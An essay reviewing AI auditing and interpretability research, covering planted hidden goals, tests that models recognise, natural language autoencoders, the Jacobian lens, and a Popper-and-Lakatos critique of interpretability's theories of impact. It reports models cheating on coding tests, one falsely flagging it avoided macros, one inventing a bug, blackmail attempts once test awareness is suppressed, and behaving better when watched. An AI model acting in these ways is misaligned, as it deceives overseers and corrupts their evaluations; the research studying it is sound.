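The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the true behaviour. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best results came from black-box tools in which another language model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. In the most successful of these, the target model continued raw text instead of answering a user, and the auditor read the output. The auditor succeeded in 58.0% of audits with this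 tool.

White-box tools did worse, and the difference depended heavily on how the target had been trained:

| How the target was trained | Five white-box tools on average, against chat alone | Best black-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% with text continuation |
| Documents, stronger training | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% with text continuation |
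| Conversations, weaker training | About equal, near 34% | Modest gains |
| Conversations, stronger training | 3.8 points worse | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

Autoencoders made little difference on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

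The table is evidence against the claim that auditors need access to a model's internals, but several features of the experiment make it weaker evidence against white-box methods. Three of the five white-box tools read activations on 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may leave no trace in those activations. The black-box tools that did best used a varied set of prompts. Text continuation is also particularly suited to models trained on documents, since it can lead them to write text like those documents. This resembles searching the training data and will not help with a goal that no document describes.

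The agent also made poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the listed tests. The autoencoder tool returned features about competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool supplies the right clue but doesn't help the auditor reach the right conclusion. The gap also affected black-box tools, and the researchers expect it may narrow as agents improve.

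Access to the model's internals helped in some cases. Using chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16 audits of that model. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic.

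In a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. These models hide an ability by not using it, so their outputs may contain no evidence of it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

No one had planted a fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

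Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests during the later stages of its training, and that autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often. The researchers made some of their steering vectors from these features and others from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they called a scenario fictional or real.

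The result shows that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Counting its good answers could not have established this, and asking the model would have required trusting its reply. This is probably the clearest case so far of a white-box method correcting a safety evaluation of a leading model.

Apart from the choice of vector, the 8% may be a poor guide to real use because steering pushes the activations into states that ordinary text may never produce, and a model in such a state may simply judge badly. Researchers can check for this by steering equally hard in unrelated directions, but a vector for "this is a test" may also carry related ideas, such as caution or suspicion, that would keep a model out of trouble in a real situation too. The result also doesn't show that the model was plotting, since a person who realises that a scenario is invented may act differently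 without any hidden aim.

Two other observations suggest the model really had improved. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness can't be the main explanation, because the model also improved in situations that could easily come up in real use, so it had no way to tell they were tests.

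The problem persisted in the next release, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage of its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of this when it didn't say so.

### Turning activations into sentences

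Awareness that a model doesn't mention is the kind of thing that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped to detect with natural language autoencoders, the tool that Yogesh criticised. Such an autoencoder compresses an activation vector h into a paragraph of text instead of a few dictionary entries. One copy of the language model, V, reads h and writes a description z, and another copy, R, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training the two together minimises the average of

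‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h

Under the formula, a description z counts as good if R can rebuild the activations from it, even if z is false or unreadable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained V on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would attend to while reading a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces biases they did not study carefully.

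The descriptions often contain errors. When V described activations from a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text did not mention. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't use the text to check a claim about what the model believes.

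Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the method indirectly. If the descriptions track a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they should mention tests more often when the model has more reason to suspect one. The researchers compared evaluations with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more natural, and steered the model towards or away from test awareness. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, though some of the differences from rewriting were within the noise.

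For Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations with users.

These percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of any sampled token mentioned a test, so a larger sample would have given a higher figure. On the blackmail test, in which a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, the method found less awareness than the model expressed, probably because the sample often missed the short passage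 where the model expressed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden goal from the study by Marks and colleagues. They gave an AI agent a natural language autoencoder that had never been trained on the invented Oxford documents. According to Anthropic, the agent uncovered the goal in 12–15% of its audits without seeing any of the model's training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that attributed the choice to known biases of reward models.

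This is better evidence about internals than the original game, because the agent could not have found the answer by searching documents. It still depended on prior knowledge, because the researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's particular habits, but not the goal behind them. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

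### Findings from audits of released models

Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders before releasing models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before any Russian word appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

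In another test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate analysis of the model's circuits also indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the calculator.

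In both cases the researchers started from visible odd behaviour, and an independent method supported the explanation, so the findings are more trustworthy than most of the evidence from planted faults. This approach also fits the debugging aim that Nanda's team now favours. The finding for Claude Mythos Preview is closer to deception. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and set a variable to indicate that it had not. The tool described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had not written that this was its purpose. Anyone who read the code could see that the variable was false, so the tool added evidence of intent, which nobody can check directly.

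### Reading the words a model could say

In July 2026 *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method that gives a list of words instead of a paragraph. Anthropic's researchers asked how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ they computed

J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

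over many positions in 1,000 texts, where h_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer and h_final the one at the last layer. Multiplying an activation vector by J converts it to the form in which the model scores its next word, and the words with the highest scores serve as a reading of it. They call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives. The older logit lens skips the multiplication, and works poorly in early layers.

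When Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, "leverage" and "scandal" appeared among the top words at the news of the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this last kind from the model's activations, and ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

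| | Said it was a test | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

This supports the earlier steering result with a different method. The experiment also doesn't give the rate at which the model would attempt blackmail in a real situation, since impairing its understanding of words such as "hypothetical" may have impaired other abilities too. In the other 93% of runs, the altered model did not attempt blackmail, and in most of those it reasoned that blackmail would be wrong regardless of its situation. The researchers concluded that test awareness was only one cause of the model's good behaviour.

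They also applied the lens to Opus 4.6 in a session where it was asked to find a bug in some code, failed, and switched to inventing one. "Panic" appeared among the top words when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared when it wrote that it would add the bug. Both appeared before the model's own text contained any word about deception. A monitor that could rely on such signals would give a short warning before the act, but one case doesn't show how often the same words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong.

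The model of Marks and colleagues is the more interesting case for Hubinger's argument. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 as it began to answer, even when it was asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version of the model without the planted goal, and the logit lens found neither word. This model, at least, kept representing its goal when the goal was irrelevant. But it was not trying to hide its thoughts from an inspector, as Hubinger's deceptive model would.

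The researchers knew which words to look for. On an ordinary question, an auditor who didn't might have overlooked "reward" and "bias", because most of the other words in the list were ones like "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

The second planted fault was cheating on coding tasks, which researchers had trained into a model first with documents that described cheating and then with practice. After practice, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer ordinary programming requests. These words were already common after the documents alone. They could be an early warning of cheating, or the lens may pick up what a model has read about itself whether or not the model acts that way.

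### What a clean audit is worth

An audit's findings can be checked, at least in part, but how much a clean result should reassure us depends on the audit's chance of finding a fault that is there. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that an auditor finds such a goal 15% of the time, the top of the range for natural language autoencoders, and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the probability that the model has a hidden goal from 10% to about 8.6%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about 2%, but only if each audit's chance of missing the goal were independent of the others. Audits of one model with one tool probably aren't independent, because whatever hid the goal the first time would hide it again.

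Even the 15% comes from a planted fault, and planted faults may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A goal that arose gradually throughout training might be spread more widely. In *AuditBench*, differences in training alone moved the average success rate from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group most resembles a future model whose fault was not planted.

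These methods may also miss some faults. The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its developers say that a well-practised bad behaviour might not pass through the part of the model that the lens reads. A model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, so a natural language autoencoder could miss a trigger that a mechanistic method might find. Natural language autoencoders also need hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which makes it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

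Cheaper and more reliable tools would reduce these problems, but researchers would still have few cases in which they know the right answer. The known faults in model organisms may not resemble natural ones, and nobody can confirm the natural faults that released models may have. Hua and others have trained models to behave differently under evaluation, so that researchers can check whether a method for suppressing test awareness makes a model act as it does when it believes that nobody is testing it. Such checks are possible only while the detector stays out of training, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

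## Does a long list of theories protect interpretability from refutation?

When sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at classification, their defenders answered that autoencoders are for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. When autoencoders then helped little in the search for planted faults, the researchers who ran the test partly blamed the AI agent using them. Both answers may be right, but an outsider could reasonably ask what result would persuade these researchers that they were wrong. Neel Nanda's longlist of twenty theories makes the question more pressing, because a researcher who loses one reason for doing interpretability can pick another.

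### What could fail

A theory of impact is a claim about how research will achieve some end. The claim that interpretability will help make AI safe cannot be refuted on its own, because the help might still come later, from another interpretability method, or on another problem. To test the claim, someone has to add a specific goal, a rival method and a date. One testable version is that by the end of 2027, auditors who use a model's internals will find planted goals more often than equally skilled auditors who can only prompt the model.

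Supporters of a theory of impact can avoid refutation if it leaves out the goal, the rival method or the date. Without a stated goal, they can count a failure at auditing as a success at something else. Without a rival, they can claim a success even if a one-line prompt would have worked as well. Without a date, they can call any failure a delay.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who made refutation the test of a scientific theory, pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that some statements can't be refuted because of their logical form. No number of black ravens refutes the statement that a white raven exists somewhere. "At least one of these twenty routes will work" has the same form. The sceptic's claim that no mechanistic technique beats simpler methods on a realistic task is easier to refute, since one good example would be enough. Adding a place and a time to a statement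 that something exists makes it refutable too, because anyone can check whether there is a white raven in this room now.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would give an interpretable representation of any activation. It measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but the team felt that it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether its hope was justified, because nobody could say what a smaller but still substantial reconstruction error meant.

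The team learned more from tasks that had a rival method. It says it would "certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from an idea as abstract as that of being tested, but the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not support this prediction.

The team now wants researchers to state their evidence in terms that don't depend on interpretability. For example, a researcher might report that an autoencoder feature affects the output and looks, on inspection, like awareness of being tested. The team considers this weaker evidence than the finding that steering with a vector made from prompts about tests makes the model attempt blackmail more often.

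### Saving a theory from a bad result

Scientists can rescue almost any theory by adding an assumption. Popper proposed accepting an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. He objected to ad hoc changes, which explain away a failure and lead to no new prediction.

In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to the predicted place. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Both proposals were risky because telescopes could test them, whereas proposing a planet that no telescope could detect would have been ad hoc.

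Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, had explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why a failed prediction leaves so much room for argument. Nobody can test a hypothesis entirely by itself. A prediction follows from a group of hypotheses, including some about the instruments, and if it fails, then at least one member of the group is false:

if H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ together imply O, and O is false, then H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are not all true

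The experiment does not show which one to give up. The failure of autoencoders to classify harmful prompts is a case of this. The team's prediction relied on at least these assumptions:

- the model represents concepts as directions
- harmful intent is one of those concepts
- training an autoencoder recovers the model's directions
- the classifier picks the right ones

The researchers could not tell which of these was wrong.

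Popper's rule helps us judge the excuses. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels explained the poor steering, which implied that better labels would help. That prediction could have failed, but it held. The idea that autoencoders are for discovery needs a similar test, such as a contest in which separate groups use different tools to search the same model without knowing what is there. The planted-fault experiments come close to this, and autoencoders have not done well in them so far.

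Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked alongside Popper in London, proposed in a 1970 essay to judge whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims that the researchers have decided not to give up. When predictions fail, they adjust other assumptions, which form a protective belt around the core. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions prove true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only account for facts that other people have already found.

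The hard core of interpretability is roughly that networks contain structure people can understand and that understanding it makes AI safer. Most of what researchers argue about belongs to the protective belt, including whether features are directions, whether autoencoders find them, and which use matters most. The two claims in the core have different records. Researchers have made new predictions about understandable structure that proved true, such as the one about removing the direction for refusal.

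The half about safety needs a different kind of novelty, a protection that people lacked and could not have got more simply. The best example so far is probably the discovery that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Lakatos thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme indefinitely, as long as they did not deny its poor record. His friend, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, objected that a standard without a time limit forbids nothing, since a scientist can always wait a little longer. Lakatos answered that the record should matter to other people, so journals could refuse to publish the programme's papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. This answer fits the dispute over interpretability well, because Segerie mostly complained about how many people the field attracts.

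### How a plan differs from a theory

Popper, Duhem and Lakatos wrote about theories, which are true or false, whereas a research agenda is a plan for how people will use their time. A plan with a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe may justify several people devoting their careers to it, even though nobody should believe a theory that has a 5% chance of being true.

Popper's complaint about irrefutable theories doesn't apply to Nanda's list, because the list describes ways a plan could succeed. A theory that fits every possible observation is empty, but a plan is better if it could succeed in several ways rather than one. Nanda preferred to keep several routes in mind for this reason.

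Supporters of a research agenda can also always blame its failure on lack of effort, because an agenda is more likely to succeed if more people work on it. Supporters of a theory lack this excuse. Planets, for example, move in the same way however many astronomers watch them. People should therefore judge an agenda against the alternatives, leaving it if they would do more good elsewhere, even if it still works a little, and staying with a struggling one if the alternatives are worse.

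### Counting the routes

Give each of nineteen routes a 5% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

After ten routes have failed, nine remain, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37. A supporter can still truthfully say that the programme has a better than one-in-three chance of success.

Now let every route depend on one shared precondition, which has a 20% chance of holding. If it holds, each route works 25% of the time, independently of the others. Each still has a 5% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so somebody who rated the routes one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now

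0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁹) ≈ 0.20

The nineteen routes have become little more than a single bet on the precondition. Each failure is now also evidence that the precondition does not hold. If it holds, the chance of ten failures is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056, and if it does not, they are certain. After ten failures, the probability that it holds has fallen from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.056) / (0.2 × 0.056 + 0.8) ≈ 0.014

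and the chance that any of the remaining nine routes works is about 1.3%.

| Routes that have failed | Chance that a remaining one works, if independent | The same, with a shared precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 20% |
| 5 | 51% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.3% |
| 15 | 19% | 0.2% |

A supporter who treats dependent routes as independent will estimate a 37% chance after ten failures, when the real chance is 1.3%. The protection comes from this mistake, and correcting it would remove the protection however long the list is.

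Dependence can also help the supporter. If one of the dependent routes works, the precondition must hold, and the chance that each of the others works rises from 5% to 25%. If the routes are independent, one success doesn't make another more likely.

All of this assumes that people can tell when a route has failed. No entry in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* has a deadline, so a route that has produced nothing after four years can still be described as late. A supporter who never rules out a route keeps the full 62%.

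### What the real routes share

The most obvious shared precondition is tools that can read a whole frontier model reliably enough for someone to act on a clean result. Nine of the twenty entries seem to need such tools: auditing, auditing for deception, auditing a training run, intervening on training, informed oversight, tools in the loss function, norms for companies, regulation, and trust between developers. One entry offers no mechanism. The other ten could work to some extent with partial tools, although this is doubtful for microscope AI and eliciting latent knowledge.

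With the same invented numbers, suppose that the nine depend on the precondition and the ten are independent. The chance that at least one of the nineteen works is about 51%. If all nine fail, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the other ten works. So how much a failure at auditing should discourage the rest of the field depends on whether the ten really are independent.

The theories may share other preconditions. Potts describes a sceptical view that faithful explanations of a system must grow more complex as the system does, until people can't use them. If this is right, forecasting, better feedback and most kinds of debugging would fail along with the audits, because they all need usable explanations. Probes and steering vectors would still work, since developers can use them without an explanation.

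Another candidate is that findings about today's models carry over to the models that matter. Nearly every entry needs this to some degree, but so do most of interpretability's rivals. Google DeepMind points out that anyone who expects transformative AI to be wildly different from language models should be less excited about basically all empirical safety work, and adds that much of what interpretability researchers do would not transfer well. If findings don't carry over, interpretability and these rivals all become less valuable, which gives nobody a reason to switch from one to another.

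*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* treats undetectable deception as a question of timing, since what matters in practice is whether it arrives before the tools for catching deception. Supporters and sceptics then disagree about dates rather than about what is possible, and both could be wrong in ways that people would notice.

### Whether the new aims were a retreat

Debugging and auditing were both near the top of the 2022 ratings, if richer data for alignment research counts as debugging, and Nanda had already named the search for deception as his fallback. Turning to these aims in 2025 was not ad hoc, because researchers had described them before the setback.

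"Audit" now refers to a much more modest aim, though. In the 2022 list, an audit could clear a model for release, whereas Google DeepMind's team now aims to explain particular suspicious acts.

Each group's earlier and later words show how openly it made such changes:

| Who | Earlier aim or claim | Later aim or claim | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | Complete reverse-engineering of networks | Measurable tasks on today's models | Announced reversal |
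| Segerie | Listing features is "doomed from the start" | He may have been wrong about whether researchers can list them | Announced partial reversal |
| Anthropic | List every feature and so rule out deliberate deception | A scan likely to find a wide range of problems | Quiet substitution |
| Gao | Full understanding | Full understanding, with weaker tests for now | Held throughout |
| Bau | Explain how models represent facts and meaning | The same, as a science of thinking | Held throughout |

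Google DeepMind's reversal is the clearest case, because it openly announced the change of goal in its post. One commenter thanked Nanda for the post, writing that "most people pivot quietly." Another researcher replied that he had announced a similar move almost a year earlier but had struggled to make his reasons concrete.

The Anthropic row is a judgement about emphasis. In *Interpretability Dreams* Olah wanted claims that hold for every input, though he called the idea speculative. In May 2024 the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the theory that people on Anthropic's team commonly gave was testing for deceptive alignment by listing features. A year later Amodei recalled a long effort towards an instrument that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, then proposed the more modest scan without presenting it as a change. No one at Anthropic had promised a certificate, so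 there was nothing to withdraw, but a reader who remembers the older aim could easily miss that the newer one gives up the claim about every input.

Some of Anthropic's changes are better documented. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah began a note called "The Next Five Hurdles" by recalling what he would have named as the field's main open problems a year earlier. Readers can compare the two lists of problems, which makes this close to the honest record-keeping that Lakatos asked for.

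Gao's case is harder to classify than the table suggests. He still aimed for full understanding when he wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, but he admits that nobody has a watertight definition of it. He also thinks researchers have an incentive not to adopt stricter tests, because nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than the last one's. Shah questioned whether the aim was still ambitious. Gao was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team, so his essay isn't evidence that the team has kept its aim.

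Google DeepMind's change has a further complication, because the team also widened the definition of its subject. It sorts research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it tries to explain behaviour:

| | Explains behaviour | Has another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Probes as monitors, steering |
| Does not use internals | Reading the chain of thought, testing prompts | Ordinary machine learning |

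The team says it has moved from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability", so it now claims work that fits at least one of the two terms, where it used to do work that fit both.

The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs in the top right cell, as the team says, and the team's investigation of shutdown resistance belongs in the bottom left. Both were useful, but neither counts as a success for mechanistic interpretability under the narrow definition. It is fine for a team to widen its interests, but anyone who uses these successes to defend a theory of impact from 2022 needs to check that the theory was about the same activity.

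On balance, the team gave up its most ambitious aim and kept routes to impact that do not depend on reading whole models reliably. But its new aims are open to more tests than the old one was.

### The case for each side

Defenders can say that a field should not rest on one argument. Different researchers follow different routes, and if the routes are separate, the failure of one is no reason to abandon the others. They can also argue that researchers in the field do change their minds in response to evidence. Google DeepMind's team deprioritized autoencoders in March 2025 and reverse-engineering by that December, in both cases after disappointing results.

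Basic science gives supporters of interpretability another defence. Bau divides his lab's work into three perspectives. The most pragmatic is catching a model in a lie. The one he considers most important is helping people keep their understanding of the world when AI does much of the thinking, and he recommends the study in which chess experts learned new ideas from AlphaZero. The third is curiosity about what thinking is. Poor results at detecting deception are no evidence against the other two perspectives. This defence would be unfair only if supporters raised money for safety and then judged the results by their contribution to science.

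Research done out of curiosity can be tested too. One of Bau's readers suggested that Galileo was curious about Jupiter because the telescope offered definite answers to questions people had only speculated about. The reader thinks something similar is now happening with questions about thought, because there is at least a faint prospect of telling wrong answers from right ones.

Critics can reply that individual researchers change their theories while the field keeps its people and its funding. In *EIS XIII*, Casper complained that whenever Anthropic published interpretability research, its staff seemed to say that they had made groundbreaking progress, that the model was even more interpretable than they had thought, and that work remained before the problem was solved. Almost any result would fit that description. He also pointed out that Anthropic does not put this work through peer review,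 where reviewers might have objected.

The commenter who thanked Nanda for changing course openly was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 because he doubted it. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's reverence for Olah. Many readers disagreed, which surprised him. He deserves some credit for his early doubt, but leaving a subject off a list is not a prediction of any particular result, so it is weak evidence that he foresaw this one.

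Google DeepMind's approach also leaves ways to avoid refutation. One commenter proposed letting researchers work without a measurable task if they can explain why one should be hard to find and why the work is worthwhile anyway. The reply called this reasonable but a high bar. The bar needs to be high because people who believe in an idea can usually explain why nobody can measure it yet.

The deeper difficulty is that even success might not be visible. Shah thinks the kind of work his colleagues do could prevent a catastrophe without anybody necessarily knowing in advance that it had solved the problem. Richard Ngo now treats knowing this in advance as a mark of the scientific approach he prefers. If Shah is right, people can test the pragmatic theory of impact on its proxy tasks but not on its final goal. Success would be easier to recognise in the work Ngo prefers, but he can't say when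 it would come.

### Predictions made before the result

In early May 2024, before Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper wrote down ten things it might contain, with probabilities. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a site where people bet on future events, preserves the list:

| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | In the paper? |
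|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an autoencoder that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| A model that loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through its autoencoder | 20% | No |
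| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting abnormal inputs, such as jailbreaks, by their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Latent adversarial training on the autoencoder's features | 10% | No |
| Edits that nobody had chosen by looking at features first | 5% | No |

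Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each item it contained and subtracted p points for each item it lacked, where p was the probability he had given that item. The three successes added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the seven misses subtracted a total of 1.00, for a score of −0.74.

The score does little to justify his disappointment with the paper. He expected 3.74 of the ten items to appear, and three did. If his probabilities were right, the expected total was zero, and if the items were also independent, the standard deviation was about 1.0, so −0.74 is well within the ordinary range. The chance that none of the bottom seven items would appear was about 33%.

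The list does show which kinds of evidence the paper offered. Casper had written that the top three had all happened in earlier work and that none of them would show that autoencoders could compete with other techniques. Any results that might have shown this were among the bottom seven. One of his readers asked why steering with features didn't count as a practical task. He replied that the researchers had picked features that looked good, steered with them, and had not compared the results with any other method. He would have preferred them to start with a fixed list of edits from someone else's paper and try to make those.

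The items were Casper's own, so the misses count against his hopes more than against anything Anthropic had claimed. Another reader thought the criticism too strong because it was important to learn whether the method scales, and independent researchers could not run that experiment. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress in the next year on evaluating how robust its approach was. Within the year, Anthropic reported the game in which teams searched a model for a hidden goal. It is debatable whether this counts as the progress he meant, since the successful teams also had the training data.

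The question on Manifold gave the whole field until May 26, 2025 to achieve at least eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the field could have achieved seven, including four of the seven hard items, and still missed. The question's creator also wrote only that he presumed it had not happened, and invited anyone who disagreed to make the case.

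Later work indirectly tested two of the hard items. Casper gave a 25% chance to fixing a harmful behaviour that was present in the autoencoder's training data and 5% to fixing a fault that was absent. When AI agents later searched a model for its planted goal, they succeeded only if the autoencoder's training text included the documents used to plant it, which is the pattern his probabilities implied. However, the agents only had to find the goal, not remove it.

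Amodei's target, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, has a goal and a date but no rival method for comparison. Nobody has said how often a tool must succeed to be reliable, what share of problems counts as "most", or what a model problem is. Even "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

Tests with planted faults provide a rough check of the target. If "most" means more than half and "reliably" means nine times in ten, no white-box tool came close to it in *AuditBench* or in the audits with natural language autoencoders. But both relied on AI agents working alone with a few tools. A company that gives its staff weeks, the training records and several methods at once should do better, so the target could still be met.

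Natural faults are harder to score because nobody knows how many there are. One workable rule would be to take every serious fault found in a released model, by any method, and check whether interpretability had flagged it before release. Anthropic could publish that count. It would also need to say beforehand whether reading a model's chain of thought counts as interpretability, because under Google DeepMind's wider definition, success with a black-box method could meet the target.

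Missing the 2027 target would not refute Amodei's longer-term bet that a reliable scan will exist within five to ten years of 2025. But it should lower confidence in that bet, because both depend on much the same progress.

### What would count against each position

No single result would settle any of these views, for Duhem's reason, but their supporters could say in advance which results would move them:

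| Position | Result that should lower confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Interpretability can help in many ways | Routes that need only partial tools keep failing for the same reason |
| Full understanding could certify a model | The strictest tests still give zero on very small networks after years of work with help from AI, or explanations grow as fast as the networks do |
| Other methods would do more | In blind contests with equal data and time, auditors who use internals repeatedly find faults that the others miss |
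| Interpretability should aim at auditing and debugging | Methods that work on one generation of models fail on the next, or prompting and reading outputs solve nearly every task |

Small networks are the fairest test of the ambitious view because its supporters can't blame failure there on size. Gao's goal of an interpretable GPT-1 is also specific enough to fail, but he gives no date for it. Adding one would be easy and would let readers distinguish slow progress from none.

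Sceptics need to be just as careful about changing what counts as evidence against them. Segerie stopped being confident that listing features was hopeless but kept his conclusion about enumerative safety. He was entitled to do so, and he admitted the mistake publicly. Still, a critic with a dozen objections can lose several without changing their view, much as a supporter with twenty routes to impact can. If sceptics accept probes as interpretability, the monitors Google has built into Gemini already count against the strong form of their claim. If they don't, they should say, before the next comparison, which white-box methods would count.

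The pragmatic view has clear rules for when to stop a project but none for when to give up the approach. Google DeepMind suggests trying an idea on a hard problem for two weeks and, if it fails, trying another idea on the same problem. This can go on indefinitely without any failure counting against the approach as a whole. The team does give one date, since it wants its work to pay off within about ten years, or by around 2035. It also says it would welcome any complex method that verifiably works on an important task, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering. If such methods began to win regularly on the team's own tasks, the team would have reason to reconsider its advice that the next researcher should probably choose pragmatic work.
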